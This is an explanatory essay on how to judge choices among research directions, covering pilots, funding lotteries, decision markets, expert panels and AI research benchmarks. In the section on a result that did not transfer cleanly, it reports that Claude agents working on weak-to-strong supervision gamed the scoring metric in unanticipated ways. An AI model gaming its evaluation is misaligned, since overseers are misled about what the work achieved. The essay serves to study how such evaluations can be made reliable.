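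Foster and colleagues found similar accuracy for much shorter pilots. They took 1,000 pairs of candidate programs from earlier runs and tried to predict which program in each pair had led to the better score. Models that only read the candidates were right 65% to 67% of the time, which corresponds to an r of about 0.5. Running pilots for 5 minutes raised accuracy to 78.5%, which was most of the gain. Accuracy reached 82.8% after 30 minutes and 84.0% after 4 hours.

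These figures are probably too favourable. Foster and colleagues dropped pairs with nearly tied scores, which are the hardest to order. They also credited each candidate with the best score that any later version of it achieved, and the agent that produced the data had spent more time developing candidates with strong early scores. A good early result therefore partly caused the later success it appeared to predict.

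How a pilot saves time also affects how well it predicts. Pilots that used all the training data predicted better than those that used a sample. Predictions became much less accurate when a pilot left out the schedule for adjusting the learning rate (how far the model changes at each training step) or simplified the way the program made varied copies of its training examples. Many of the candidate programs depended on these details to work, so a pilot needs to keep them.

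Drug companies have long used pilots that predict poorly, testing compounds on cells and animals before trying them in people. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) report that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though science and technology advanced greatly. They modelled the search for drugs and calculated that changing the correlation between test results and results in patients by 0.1 can matter as much as changing the number of compounds a company can screen tenfold, or even a hundredfold.

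Their calculation concerns very rare successes. The effect is smaller for ordinary research proposals but goes in the same direction. In the bell-curve model, picking the best of 100 pilots with r = 0.5 gives an expected full result 1.25 standard deviations above average, and so does picking the best of ten with r = 0.81. If the safety team can make its pilots realistic enough to raise r from 0.5 to 0.81, it gains as much as it would from collecting and piloting 90 more proposals.

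### A result that did not transfer cleanly

Each of these correlations describes a particular jump in scale. An experiment by Anthropic shows what can happen with a larger jump. Anthropic researchers gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method's score was the share of a performance gap it recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

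Two researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for another five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and recovered 97%. According to Anthropic, this cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion.

The method did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic uses in its products. We would expect some loss when anyone picks the best of many small-scale attempts, as the table of correlations shows. The agents may also have fitted their method to the particular models and data. Anthropic says in its technical report that the agents gamed the score in ways its researchers had not anticipated, and that the main difficulty now is designing tests on which agents can make progress without overfitting. Humans had chosen the problem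 and the scoring rule, so the 97% is strong evidence that the agents could search for methods but little evidence about whether they could pick a direction.

Anthropic (2026) describes a more successful follow-up, in which agents looked for ways to make a model less deceptive. The best method they found on a model with 2 billion parameters also worked on one 4.5 times as large, and it made the model behave more safely in a separate test with longer conversations. The increase in model size in *DataDecide* was similar, about sevenfold. So there is decent evidence that results carry over to somewhat larger models, but much less that they carry over to models many times larger still.

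The safety team could measure r for its own pilots, but only if it fully tries some directions whose pilots went badly. If it continues only with directions whose pilots went well, restricted range will make the pilots look less accurate than they are, as it does with review scores among funded grants.

### Directions that pilots undervalue

Pilots can be consistently misleading about one kind of research direction even when the average correlation is high. Some methods help only at large scale. Suppose method A improves a model's score by 2 points at any size. Method B lowers the score by 1 point at 100 million parameters, but its effect improves by a point each time the model grows tenfold. A does better in pilots at both 100 million and 1 billion parameters, and B overtakes it only above 100 billion. Similarly, for decades no feasible experiment could show what neural networks would do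 on faster hardware.

Running each pilot at two sizes would show that B is improving and A is not. But this takes extra computing, and Magnusson and colleagues found that none of the eight methods they tried for extrapolating from several sizes gave better decisions than ranking the options at one size with the same amount of computing. They were comparing collections of text, where such reversals may be uncommon. Running a second size makes more sense when the proposal gives a reason to expect that scale will help.

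Other directions need months of groundwork before they produce anything. The safety team's sabotage tests are only useful if they are realistic, and a version built in two weeks would probably not be. If models didn't sabotage anything in it, the team would learn only that a crude test had found nothing. To get useful information about the direction, the team could instead pilot only the step it doubts most, for example by carefully building one scenario and checking whether models can tell it from real work.

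Small pilots suit theoretical work least. A mathematical account of when one model can safely supervise another may be worth more than any of the experiments, but a short pilot of it would produce no statistic to compare with a threshold. An experiment might test one consequence of a theory, but most of the work is developing the theory first.

The format of a pilot can also shape what people and agents propose. In the test by Kanke, every experiment had to run on one GPU, use models of at most 8 billion parameters, and involve no human participants. Reviewers found that 66% of the delivered experiments built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. The models may rarely propose new directions under any format, but a person or agent who knows that every experiment must produce a numerical result within 45 minutes has little reason to suggest a direction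 that can't be tested that way.

An evaluator should therefore treat some pilot results as missing. If three of the safety team's ten proposals depend on scale, groundwork or theory, the pilots can fairly compare the other seven, which form 21 of the 45 pairs. The outcomes of those three remain unknown, so the worst-case bounds still apply to them. The team should have to name the three before any pilot runs and say what early result would make it abandon each one. Otherwise it could excuse a poor pilot of any proposal it favours by claiming that the proposal works only at scale.

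## Assigning directions at random and running them side by side

Full attempts avoid the weaknesses of pilots, but they take too many resources to run for every option. An evaluator can still learn a lot from a few of them by using random assignment or selection. Assigning ideas to executors at random keeps the strong executors from all ending up with one kind of idea. The evaluator can also pick at random which rejected proposals get a full attempt, which gives a fair sample of what the chooser turned down. A different approach is to give several choosers the same problem and budget and compare their final results.

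### Ideas assigned by lot

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether a language model's research ideas are as good as experts' ideas once carried out. The ideas came from an earlier study in which human experts and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had proposed projects small enough to finish in three months, mostly new ways of prompting language models. Forty-three researchers each carried out one idea, 24 from the agent and 19 from the experts. They spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a four-page paper.

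Each researcher first named the topics they knew, and a random draw within those topics then gave them an idea without revealing its source. If the researchers had picked for themselves, they might have avoided the weaker ideas. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method, and Si and colleagues checked every change. Fifty-eight reviewers, who also didn't know the sources, then scored the finished projects from 1 to 10. Reviewers in the earlier study, some of them the same people, had scored the written ideas:

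| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas scored 0.8 points higher overall than the experts' before execution and 0.6 points lower afterwards. Their scores fell more than the experts' on all four measures, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.004 for the overall score).

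The study shows that the model's ideas lost their lead, but the evidence that the experts' ideas ended up better is much weaker. With one average score per project, the 0.6-point gap could easily be luck (p = 0.175). Treating all 181 reviews as independent makes the gap statistically significant, but reviews of the same project all reflect that project's strengths and weaknesses, so the first test is more trustworthy.

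Part of the fall came from plans that were too expensive to carry out. Six of the model's ideas called for human evaluators, such as native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the model's ideas still fell further than the human ones. Reviewers of the written ideas had also tended to assume that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, the missing comparisons and how much computing the method needed. Both groups faced this tougher review, so it doesn't by itself explain why the model's ideas fell further.

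The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the model's ideas and 0.16 for the experts' ideas. Someone who had used the earlier scores to decide which ideas to run might therefore have done no better than chance. The samples are small, however, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's ideas runs from about −0.5 to 0.3.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, give another reason to distrust judgments based on text alone. They showed a judge 26 pairs, each containing an idea its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. Some of those rewrites might have been better, but the authors had revised their own versions in response to real results.

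Dropouts are a possible weakness in the execution study. Sixty-six researchers started and 43 finished. Only one left because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out, and the rest gave personal reasons. If some of them really left because their projects were going badly, the finished projects look better than the full set would have.

Nobody in the study chose among the ideas, so the results compare two sources of ideas rather than scoring a chooser. But all 43 projects now have results, so an evaluator could test a chooser by asking it to rank the written ideas. Wen and colleagues used unpublished ideas of this kind in their prediction test. The projects are now public, so a newer model may have seen the results in training.

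### Lotteries among proposals that passed review

Several research funders already hold lotteries. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began funding applicants at random from a shortlist drawn up by reviewers. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, used this as a randomised trial and followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39), and the ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43). The trial was too small to rule out that winning cut a researcher's output by a third or raised it by more than a third. Philip Clarke, one of its authors, told HERC, a health economics research centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive but an important proof of concept.

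Even a much larger trial of this kind wouldn't measure the value of the research directions, because it compares the publication and citation counts of researchers who won funding with those of researchers who didn't. A researcher who lost may have published just as many papers on something else, or found other money for the same idea. To learn about the directions, the evaluator would have to find out whether anyone pursued each proposal.

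The Austrian Science Fund has run its 1000 Ideas programme for speculative projects since 2019. Its board screens anonymous applications, an international jury decides which are fundable, and a lottery helps pick the winners. The grants range from €50,000 to €175,000 and last up to two years. The consultancy Technopolis surveyed and interviewed applicants for its *Evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme* (2026). According to Vingre's summary in *Funding high-risk research*, citation results varied significantly more among these projects than among those with the fund's conventional grants. About a quarter of the winners said their project had missed its original aims.

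A funder of speculative research would hope for a wider spread. But the programme also hides applicants' names, asks for risky ideas and gives smaller grants, so the lottery may have contributed little to the spread.

Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences in the UK, has awarded its small research grants by lottery among applications that pass a quality threshold. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards of up to £10,000 from more than 1,200 applications. Its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025) reports that applicants and winners have become more diverse, and that the Academy has extended the trial to 2028 so that analysts can study longer-term research outcomes.

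All three funders hold the draw after reviewers have removed the proposals they think are too weak. The winners are a fair sample of the shortlist, but they provide no evidence about the proposals that missed it. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals, shortlists 400 and draws 200, of which 80 succeed. About 160 of the 400 shortlisted proposals were probably good. The 600 rejected by reviewers could include anywhere from 0 to 600 good ones, so the base rate across all 1,000 proposals could be anywhere from about 16% to 76%.

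### Drawing from the rejected proposals

To score the screening, the funder would have to include the rejected proposals in the draw. An evaluator could arrange it like this:

1. Remove any proposal that would be unsafe, illegal or impossible, and list these separately.
2. Have the chooser rank the rest and give each a probability of success.
3. Fill most of the slots from the top of the ranking.
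4. Fill the remaining slots by a public draw from everything else, and record each proposal's chance.
5. Give the drawn projects the same budget as the chosen ones, and don't tell the executors which are which.
6. Have someone who doesn't know which projects came from the draw judge the results.

A random draw decides which rejected proposals run, so unrecorded reasons can't influence that choice. The evaluator also knows each proposal's exact probability of being run and can use it for inverse propensity weighting.

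Suppose a funder has 500 proposals and 100 slots. It normally funds its 100 favourites, and half of them succeed. Now it funds 90 favourites and draws 10 of the other 410, which succeed 20% of the time. Its expected success rate is

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%

so the lottery costs 3 successes in 100 projects. In general, the cost is the share of slots in the draw multiplied by the gap between the two success rates. If the rejected proposals were as good as the chosen ones, the lottery would cost nothing. A funder with poor judgment therefore pays little to find that out, while a funder with excellent judgment pays more to confirm it.

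This calculation treats all successes as equally valuable. If the favourites are also worth more when they succeed, the lottery loses more than 3%. If one rejected proposal in a hundred is worth fifty ordinary ones, the lottery could make up for that loss, but a draw of ten would usually miss such a proposal.

A single round provides little evidence. Suppose 45 of the 90 favourites and 2 of the 10 drawn proposals succeed. Each drawn proposal represents 41 rejected ones, so an estimated 82 of the 410 are good. With only ten draws, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from about 3% to 56%, or from 10 to 228 good proposals. The base rate could therefore be as low as 11% or as high as 55%, and the funder's 50% success rate falls inside that range.

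### How many projects it takes

Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the two groups are the same size, each needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

projects, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. To tell a success rate of 30% from one of 20%, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

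projects in each group. If each project took 18 person-months, like the lie detector, the two groups together would take 870 person-years. A larger gap is far easier to see. Telling 50% from 20% takes about 36 projects per group.

A funder that assigns only a tenth of its slots at random needs fewer random projects but more projects in total. To detect a gap of 30% to 20%, it needs about 144 random projects and 1,300 chosen ones. That would take more than 14 years with 100 slots a year, or six rounds with 244 awards per round. To detect a gap of 50% to 20%, it needs about 17 random projects, which a funder with 100 slots a year would have within two years.

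The safety team has three slots a year, so assigning a tenth of them at random would give it about one random project every three years. That might turn up a surprise, but it could never give the team a reliable score.

Comparing two choosers takes fewer projects if the evaluator uses the lottery only where they disagree. Suppose an AI system and the safety team choose from the same lists and agree on 70% of their picks. The agreed picks go ahead as usual. For the rest, the evaluator pairs a proposal that only the AI system picked with one that only the team picked, and flips a coin to decide which one runs.

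If the AI system's contested picks succeed 30% of the time and the team's succeed 20% of the time, the evaluator needs about 290 contested picks from each to detect the difference. Comparing the success rates of their full portfolios would take about 3,300 projects per group, because the shared picks shrink the gap from 10 percentage points to 3. Even 290 from each is far more than a single team could run, but a group of laboratories or a large funder could reach that number by pooling contested picks.

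Small experiments run by AI systems make these numbers affordable. Those in Kanke's test cost about $3 each, so 580 would cost less than $2,000, but experiments that small have all the limits of pilots.

### Honest forecasts about options that might not run

A lottery also gives the chooser a reason to be honest about the options it plans to reject, because some of them may be run. In the record described earlier, the safety team gives a probability for each of the ten proposals. If the seven it rejects can never run, no result will contradict its probabilities for them, and it could give each one 5% just to make its three picks look like the obvious choice.

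Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets. In an ordinary prediction market, people earn money by making the market's forecast of an event more accurate. In a decision market, they forecast what would happen under each possible action. The decision maker sees these forecasts and picks an action, and the forecasts for the other actions are void.

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, illustrate the problem with the example of a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert knows that A's real chance is 70% and that the market is right about B. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and her correction to A's forecast earns nothing because A never does the project. If she instead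 claims that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and she gets paid for her correction.

Hiring A some of the time is not enough to fix this. Suppose the market pays the expert the amount by which she reduces the squared error of the forecast, as in the Brier score. Correcting A from 60% to 70% earns (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01 on average if A gets the job. Falsely moving B from 80% to 60% loses (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 on average if B gets it. Her expected payment under three rules is:

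| Rule | Honest report | False report that B has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the developer with the higher forecast | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hire the developer with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| The same, but divide each payment by the chance that the developer had of being hired | 0.01 | −0.03 |

Under the second rule, the expert still earns more on average by lying, because the lie raises A's chance of being hired from 10% to 90%. The third rule cancels that gain by dividing the payment by A's chance of being hired. If that chance is 10%, she gets ten times the payment one time in ten. Her expected payment no longer depends on whom the manager is likely to hire, so she does best by giving her real opinion of both candidates. Inverse propensity weighting uses the same division.

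Chen, Kash and colleagues also prove that no payment rule works if some option has no chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts agree about every option except one that will never run. Any report then earns both of them the same expected payment, because the outcome they disagree about is never observed, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer her own honest report. Chen, Kash and colleagues credit Othman and Sandholm with first showing that honest forecasting fails when the decision maker always picks the option that looks best.

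The safety team could apply this by filling two slots with its top-ranked proposals and drawing the third at random from the other eight. Each would have a one-in-eight chance of being chosen, so the evaluator would multiply the score of the one that runs by eight. This would give the team a reason to state its real opinion of all ten.

Scores vary more when an option has a smaller chance of being chosen. If A has a 10% chance and gets the job, the expert who corrected A's forecast receives 0.7 if A finishes on time and loses 1.3 if A is late. If A has a 1% chance, she receives 7 or loses 13. As the smallest chance approaches zero, the decision maker's largest possible payment grows without limit. A funder therefore can't keep forecasters honest by giving the proposals it would otherwise reject a one-in-a-million chance unless it can cover very large payments.

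The proof assumes that the expert cares only about maximising her average payment. People who rank research proposals often also want their own favourite to run. In the example, the false report raises A's chance of being hired by 80 percentage points and costs the expert 0.04, so she will still lie if hiring A is worth more than 0.05 to her for some other reason. The decision maker can raise all the payments to outweigh such interests, or ask for forecasts from people who gain nothing from either choice.

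### Several choosers with one problem

In *TasteVal*, the October 2026 benchmark mentioned earlier, every chooser, called a Researcher, gets the same eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training text for a small language model. The Researcher picks an experiment, reads the report and decides what to try next. A separate agent called the Coder writes and runs all the code for the experiments. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model.

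Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU or after 120 hours in total. Thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours, so a Researcher that can foresee a bad result can use that computing time for something else.

*TasteVal* recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The models were compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, which is a higher standard than a typical expert's attempt. Each model made six attempts per problem, except that two models refused one problem.

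The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert needed to reach a score divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 GPU-hours and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model finishes behind the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. For example, if the model needed 40 GPU-hours to reach its final score and the expert reached that score in 10, the model's multiplier is 0.25. The benchmark averages these ratios over attempts and problems, with an extra step that compares recent models through Claude Opus 5.0.

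Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, a model would reach the expert's final score in about 17 GPU-hours instead of 40. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems, and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. The interval excludes 1, which is good evidence that the model used its computing time better than the best expert attempts on problems of this kind, though a different group of experts could have set a different standard.

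The budgets were equal in GPU-hours but not in money. An attempt cost $282 on average for Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of salaries. An evaluator has to decide which resource to hold equal. Anthropic's comparison of two researchers with a group of agents on weak supervision held neither time nor money equal, so it is weaker evidence about who chose better.

A fixed Coder might also hold back a model that works better alone. *TasteVal* checked this with Claude Opus 4.8, whose multiplier was 0.84 as a Researcher and 0.80 when it wrote its own code, a difference well within the margin of error.

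### A score for the whole sequence

The compute multiplier reflects an entire series of decisions. After each experiment, the Researcher decides whether to believe the result, whether to continue with the idea and what to try next, and each decision changes the options that follow. Nobody runs the experiments the Researcher passed over, so the evaluator can't tell which decisions were mistakes.

The other attempts do show what score was possible. If an expert reached a score of 1 under the same budget and a model reached 0.6, the model could have done at least 0.4 better, whatever the untried experiments would have shown. Parallel runs therefore give a minimum value for the regret over the whole attempt. The true regret may be larger, because there may be a better approach that nobody found. Part of the gap may also be luck, so repeated attempts are useful.

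A good total score can hide weaknesses in particular research skills. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure it. The model also bundled several training runs into one experiment and seldom dropped an idea halfway through. An evaluator would need to test separately whether a model interprets its own results reliably.

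The choice of measure also affects how quickly the models seem to be improving. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of compute used, have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Once a model passes the expert's final score, its direct comparison with the expert depends only on how soon it got there, so any further improvement doesn't count. The final scores are more relevant to someone who cares about the best result available rather than the time saved.

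### Fixed problems and fast feedback

*TasteVal* gives the Researcher the problem and a clear measure of success, and scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes. The safety team lacks these advantages when it compares a lie detector with a set of sabotage tests. It must first decide which problem matters, and it may wait a year for the answer.

One of the benchmark's side experiments comes a little closer to ordinary research. On four of the problems, the models no longer saw the scoring rule, the validation data or their scores, so they had to build their own measures of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with four problems, the interval for that drop includes no change. The experts never tried this harder version, and they might have done worse too. The result is still a reason for caution about applying the 2.3 to research where nobody has supplied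 a score.

Good scores on these problems didn't require new ideas. A model sorted 540 of the models' final solutions by how much they departed from published methods. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the experts' solutions. Most of the better attempts combined existing methods in a new way. Forty GPU-hours may be too little for anything more original, in which case the benchmark can't show whether people or models would be better at finding more original solutions.

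An evaluator could extend parallel runs to the choice of direction by giving two choosers the same ten proposals and enough staff to pursue three each. At 18 person-months per project, one portfolio would take 4.5 person-years, and six repetitions to average out luck would take 27 person-years per chooser. The evaluator would also need to compare unlike results. Parallel runs on a fixed problem produce scores on the same scale, but if one chooser's projects produce a working lie detector and the other's produce a realistic set of sabotage tests, somebody has to judge which is worth more.

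## Asking experts about the options not taken

If nobody has tried a rejected direction or is likely to, an evaluator can still ask people who know the field how it would have gone. A few experts could give their views on the safety team's seven rejected proposals within days, while seven projects as large as the lie detector one would take more than ten person-years. But the experts' answers are only opinions, so the evaluator has to find out how reliable they are.

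Experts' answers about the rejected options depend partly on what they know at the time. They can answer using only the information the team had when it chose, or they can answer years later, knowing how the chosen directions turned out and what other groups have since discovered. Experts who know the later results have more evidence about what a direction was worth, but they are worse at judging what a sensible team could have foreseen.

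### How much do safety researchers agree?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare proposals that nobody had carried out. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have led to these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer them. The team kept 135 of the new proposals, three for each of 45 questions.

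Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Four of them read each set of three, gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5, and said whether their confidence was weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, talked through their disagreements and revised their scores. This let Baig and colleagues check each researcher's preferences against those of the two people who had not been part of the same conversation:

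| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

First-round agreement was 53%, close to the 50% expected if two researchers guessed. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Agreement rose to 68% only among judgments that researchers still made with strong confidence after talking, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging did not, although the samples are small.

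To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 qualifying pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer on 77% of these.

That estimate involves some guesswork. Most pairs combine proposals from different questions, and often no researcher outside the original conversation had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore compared scores from outside researchers chosen at random, one for each proposal. Agreement was 83% on pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs out of 92.

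The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The confidence intervals are about 10 percentage points either side, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, we would expect the luckiest to score about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which is some evidence of real ability.

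The models' choices also seem to depend on different qualities from the researchers' choices. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. A model's judgments of importance predicted its own choices well (correlations of 0.56 to 0.83) but hardly predicted the researchers' choices (0.07 to 0.23). Its judgments of novelty predicted the researchers' choices better (0.36 to 0.51) but were only weakly related to its own. The researchers may have been tired of familiar ideas, or known that those ideas leave less to discover.

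### What happens to the contested pairs?

The 77% is a measure of agreement, and the researchers could agree and be wrong. Suppose two researchers each have a probability a of picking the better proposal, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Under this assumption, 53% agreement means that each researcher is right 62% of the time, 68% agreement means 80%, and 77% means 87%. Researchers who agree only slightly more often than chance may therefore still judge better than chance. But mistakes in a small field are unlikely to be independent, because people read the same papers and talk to each other, and researchers who share a false theory will agree even when they are wrong.

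Baig and colleagues had good reason to filter their data, since a label that other experts reject half the time is a poor answer key. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, researchers preferred human proposals to AI ones about half the time. Baig and colleagues attributed this mostly to noise, rather than to the proposals being equally good, because the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time.

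A filter for strong agreement tends to remove the cases where a funder most needs good judgment. These are cases where researchers have different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, or weigh importance, novelty and practicality differently. When a model sorted 129 disagreements by main cause, using the reasons researchers gave, the first kind made up 23% and the second 21%. In another 17% somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can fix those problems.

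Suppose that 40 of 100 pairs are clear and 60 are contested, and that somebody later runs every proposal:

| | Researchers right | AI system right |
|---|---|---|
| 40 clear pairs | 90% | 80% |
| 60 contested pairs | 50% | 70% |
| All 100 pairs | 66% | 74% |

A benchmark made only of the clear pairs would show the researchers ahead by 10 points, although the AI system is better overall. With different numbers, leaving out the contested pairs could hide an AI system's weakness on them.

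The benchmark still contains some disagreement, because Baig and colleagues selected pairs by one researcher's confidence and scores. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside ratings went against the preferred answer, and on 6 they were evenly split. One researcher also supplied the preferred answer for 38 pairs, so a model can lose points because its answers don't match that person's taste. An evaluator who builds a similar test should keep the contested pairs and report them separately. If the experts disagree about a fact, a pilot might settle it, so those pairs are a good use of a small experimental budget.

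### Comparing a model with what researchers did next

An evaluator can avoid recruiting a panel by using a decision that a researcher has already made. Trehan and Chopra used the next steps that authors recommended in their own papers, pairing each with an alternative. The eight models they tested chose the authors' direction in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, counting a pair only if the model chose that direction in both orders of the options. Trehan and Chopra call this alignment rather than accuracy, because the alternative might have been the better direction.

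For example, one of their pairs describes a system, apparently the one built by Si and colleagues, that learned to propose simple ideas because complicated ones often failed to run. Its developers recommended improving the program that carries out the ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the other option, changing how the system checks and rewards ideas. Both are reasonable responses, and nobody can say which is better without trying them.

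Alignment can also be high without any judgment of which direction is better. In 64 of the 80 pairs, the authors' direction was closer in meaning to the project description than the alternative was. A program that always picked the closer text would have matched the authors 80% of the time, more often than any of the eight models did.

When the models disagreed with the authors, they often disagreed in the same way. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models firmly preferred the alternative. They often chose a new method when the authors had recommended work on data or infrastructure. The models may share a bias towards work that sounds more original, or the authors may have recommended what was convenient for them. We can't tell which from the choices alone.

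Papers usually leave out the directions that their authors tried and dropped. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of these from Git, which keeps every saved version of a project's code. A language model read the histories of 599 machine-learning projects and listed the research decisions in each. It found 13,271, of which 76.3% survived to the end of the recorded history. The projects' researchers had replaced 12.1% and abandoned 11.5% without a clear replacement.

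These histories are useful to an evaluator because they are dated records of real options that researchers gave up. Gong and colleagues used them to test whether a model could predict a project's next decision. A second model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for its similarity to what the researchers did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged 1.26 when given only one earlier decision. It averaged 1.70 when also given lessons drawn from other projects' histories, and 1.50 when the lessons came from finished papers instead.

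A high score on this test, like a match with later papers, shows only that the model tends to make the same choices as researchers. The researchers later dropped or replaced nearly a quarter of the recorded decisions, so a model that predicted the problem and suggested something else would lose points. Some of those decisions may still have been sensible steps that taught the researchers what to do next. Every project in the data also led to a paper at a major machine-learning conference, so the histories omit projects that failed completely.

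### Better designs, but perhaps not better questions

A proposal combines a question with a plan for answering it, and experts may be able to judge one much more reliably than the other. Hall and Myers (2026) separated the two in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, using a test they call SnyderBench. They gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 papers by the political scientist Jim Snyder, who supervised Hall's doctorate. Each model then wrote 15 proposals for studies of American politics, which produced more than 260 usable proposals across all models.

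Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which was which. Some graders were AI models and others were doctoral candidates in American politics who did not know Snyder's work well. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach us more about something important if nobody already knew the answer.

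GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all the models the two companies released from January 2026 on beat his more than half the time. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which some accident of law or history makes two groups comparable. Snyder wrote many of his papers decades ago, so part of this gain may come from methods that political scientists have developed since.

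The graders still found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's. However, Hall and Myers also report that the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. They suggest that the value of a question in political science may not be stable enough for a model to learn to aim at it. Or the graders may have needed more time and a chance to talk, since safety researchers also barely agreed before discussion. Until somebody tests this, the evidence that models choose worse questions is weak, as is any evidence that they choose equally good ones.

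A high score for design would give the safety team a reason to let an AI system plan the lie detector once the team has chosen that project, but little reason to let the system choose between the lie detector and the sabotage tests.

### Paying experts to predict each other

Experts who guess about untaken directions have little reason to try hard, because their guesses will never be checked against a result. In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring to reward careful answers to questions that nobody can resolve. Two panels work separately, and each expert earns more the closer her forecast comes to the other panel's median.

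Suppose the question is whether the sabotage tests would have worked. An expert on the first panel reports a probability r and pays a penalty equal to the squared difference between r and the second panel's median. If she expects that median to be m on average, her expected penalty is

(r − m)² + variance of the median

which is lowest when r equals m. If the second panel consists of competent people who have the same evidence and are trying to get the answer right, her best guess at their median is her own best estimate of the truth. She then has a reason to read the proposal closely and think about it.

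The incentive fails when she knows something the other panel doesn't. Suppose she once built similar tests at another laboratory and believes the rejected tests had a 60% chance of working, but most of the field thinks such tests are hopeless, so she expects the other panel's median to be 20%. Her average penalty would be (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 higher if she reported 60% than if she reported 20%. She therefore does best by repeating the field's mistake, and the evaluator sees two panels that agree.

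The evaluator can reduce this problem by including some directions whose results will become known. If a share s of the questions use the real result in place of the other panel's median, and the expert can't tell which ones, her best report is

r = s × 60% + (1 − s) × 20%

An expert whose own estimate is 60% would report 24% if a tenth of the questions are scored against real results, and 40% if half are. She would report 60% only if all of them are. Running a random few of the rejected proposals and scaling up the scores, as in a decision market, gives experts a better incentive to report what they believe, if the evaluator can afford it. Otherwise, it helps to recruit the second panel from people with different training, who are less likely to share the first panel's mistakes.

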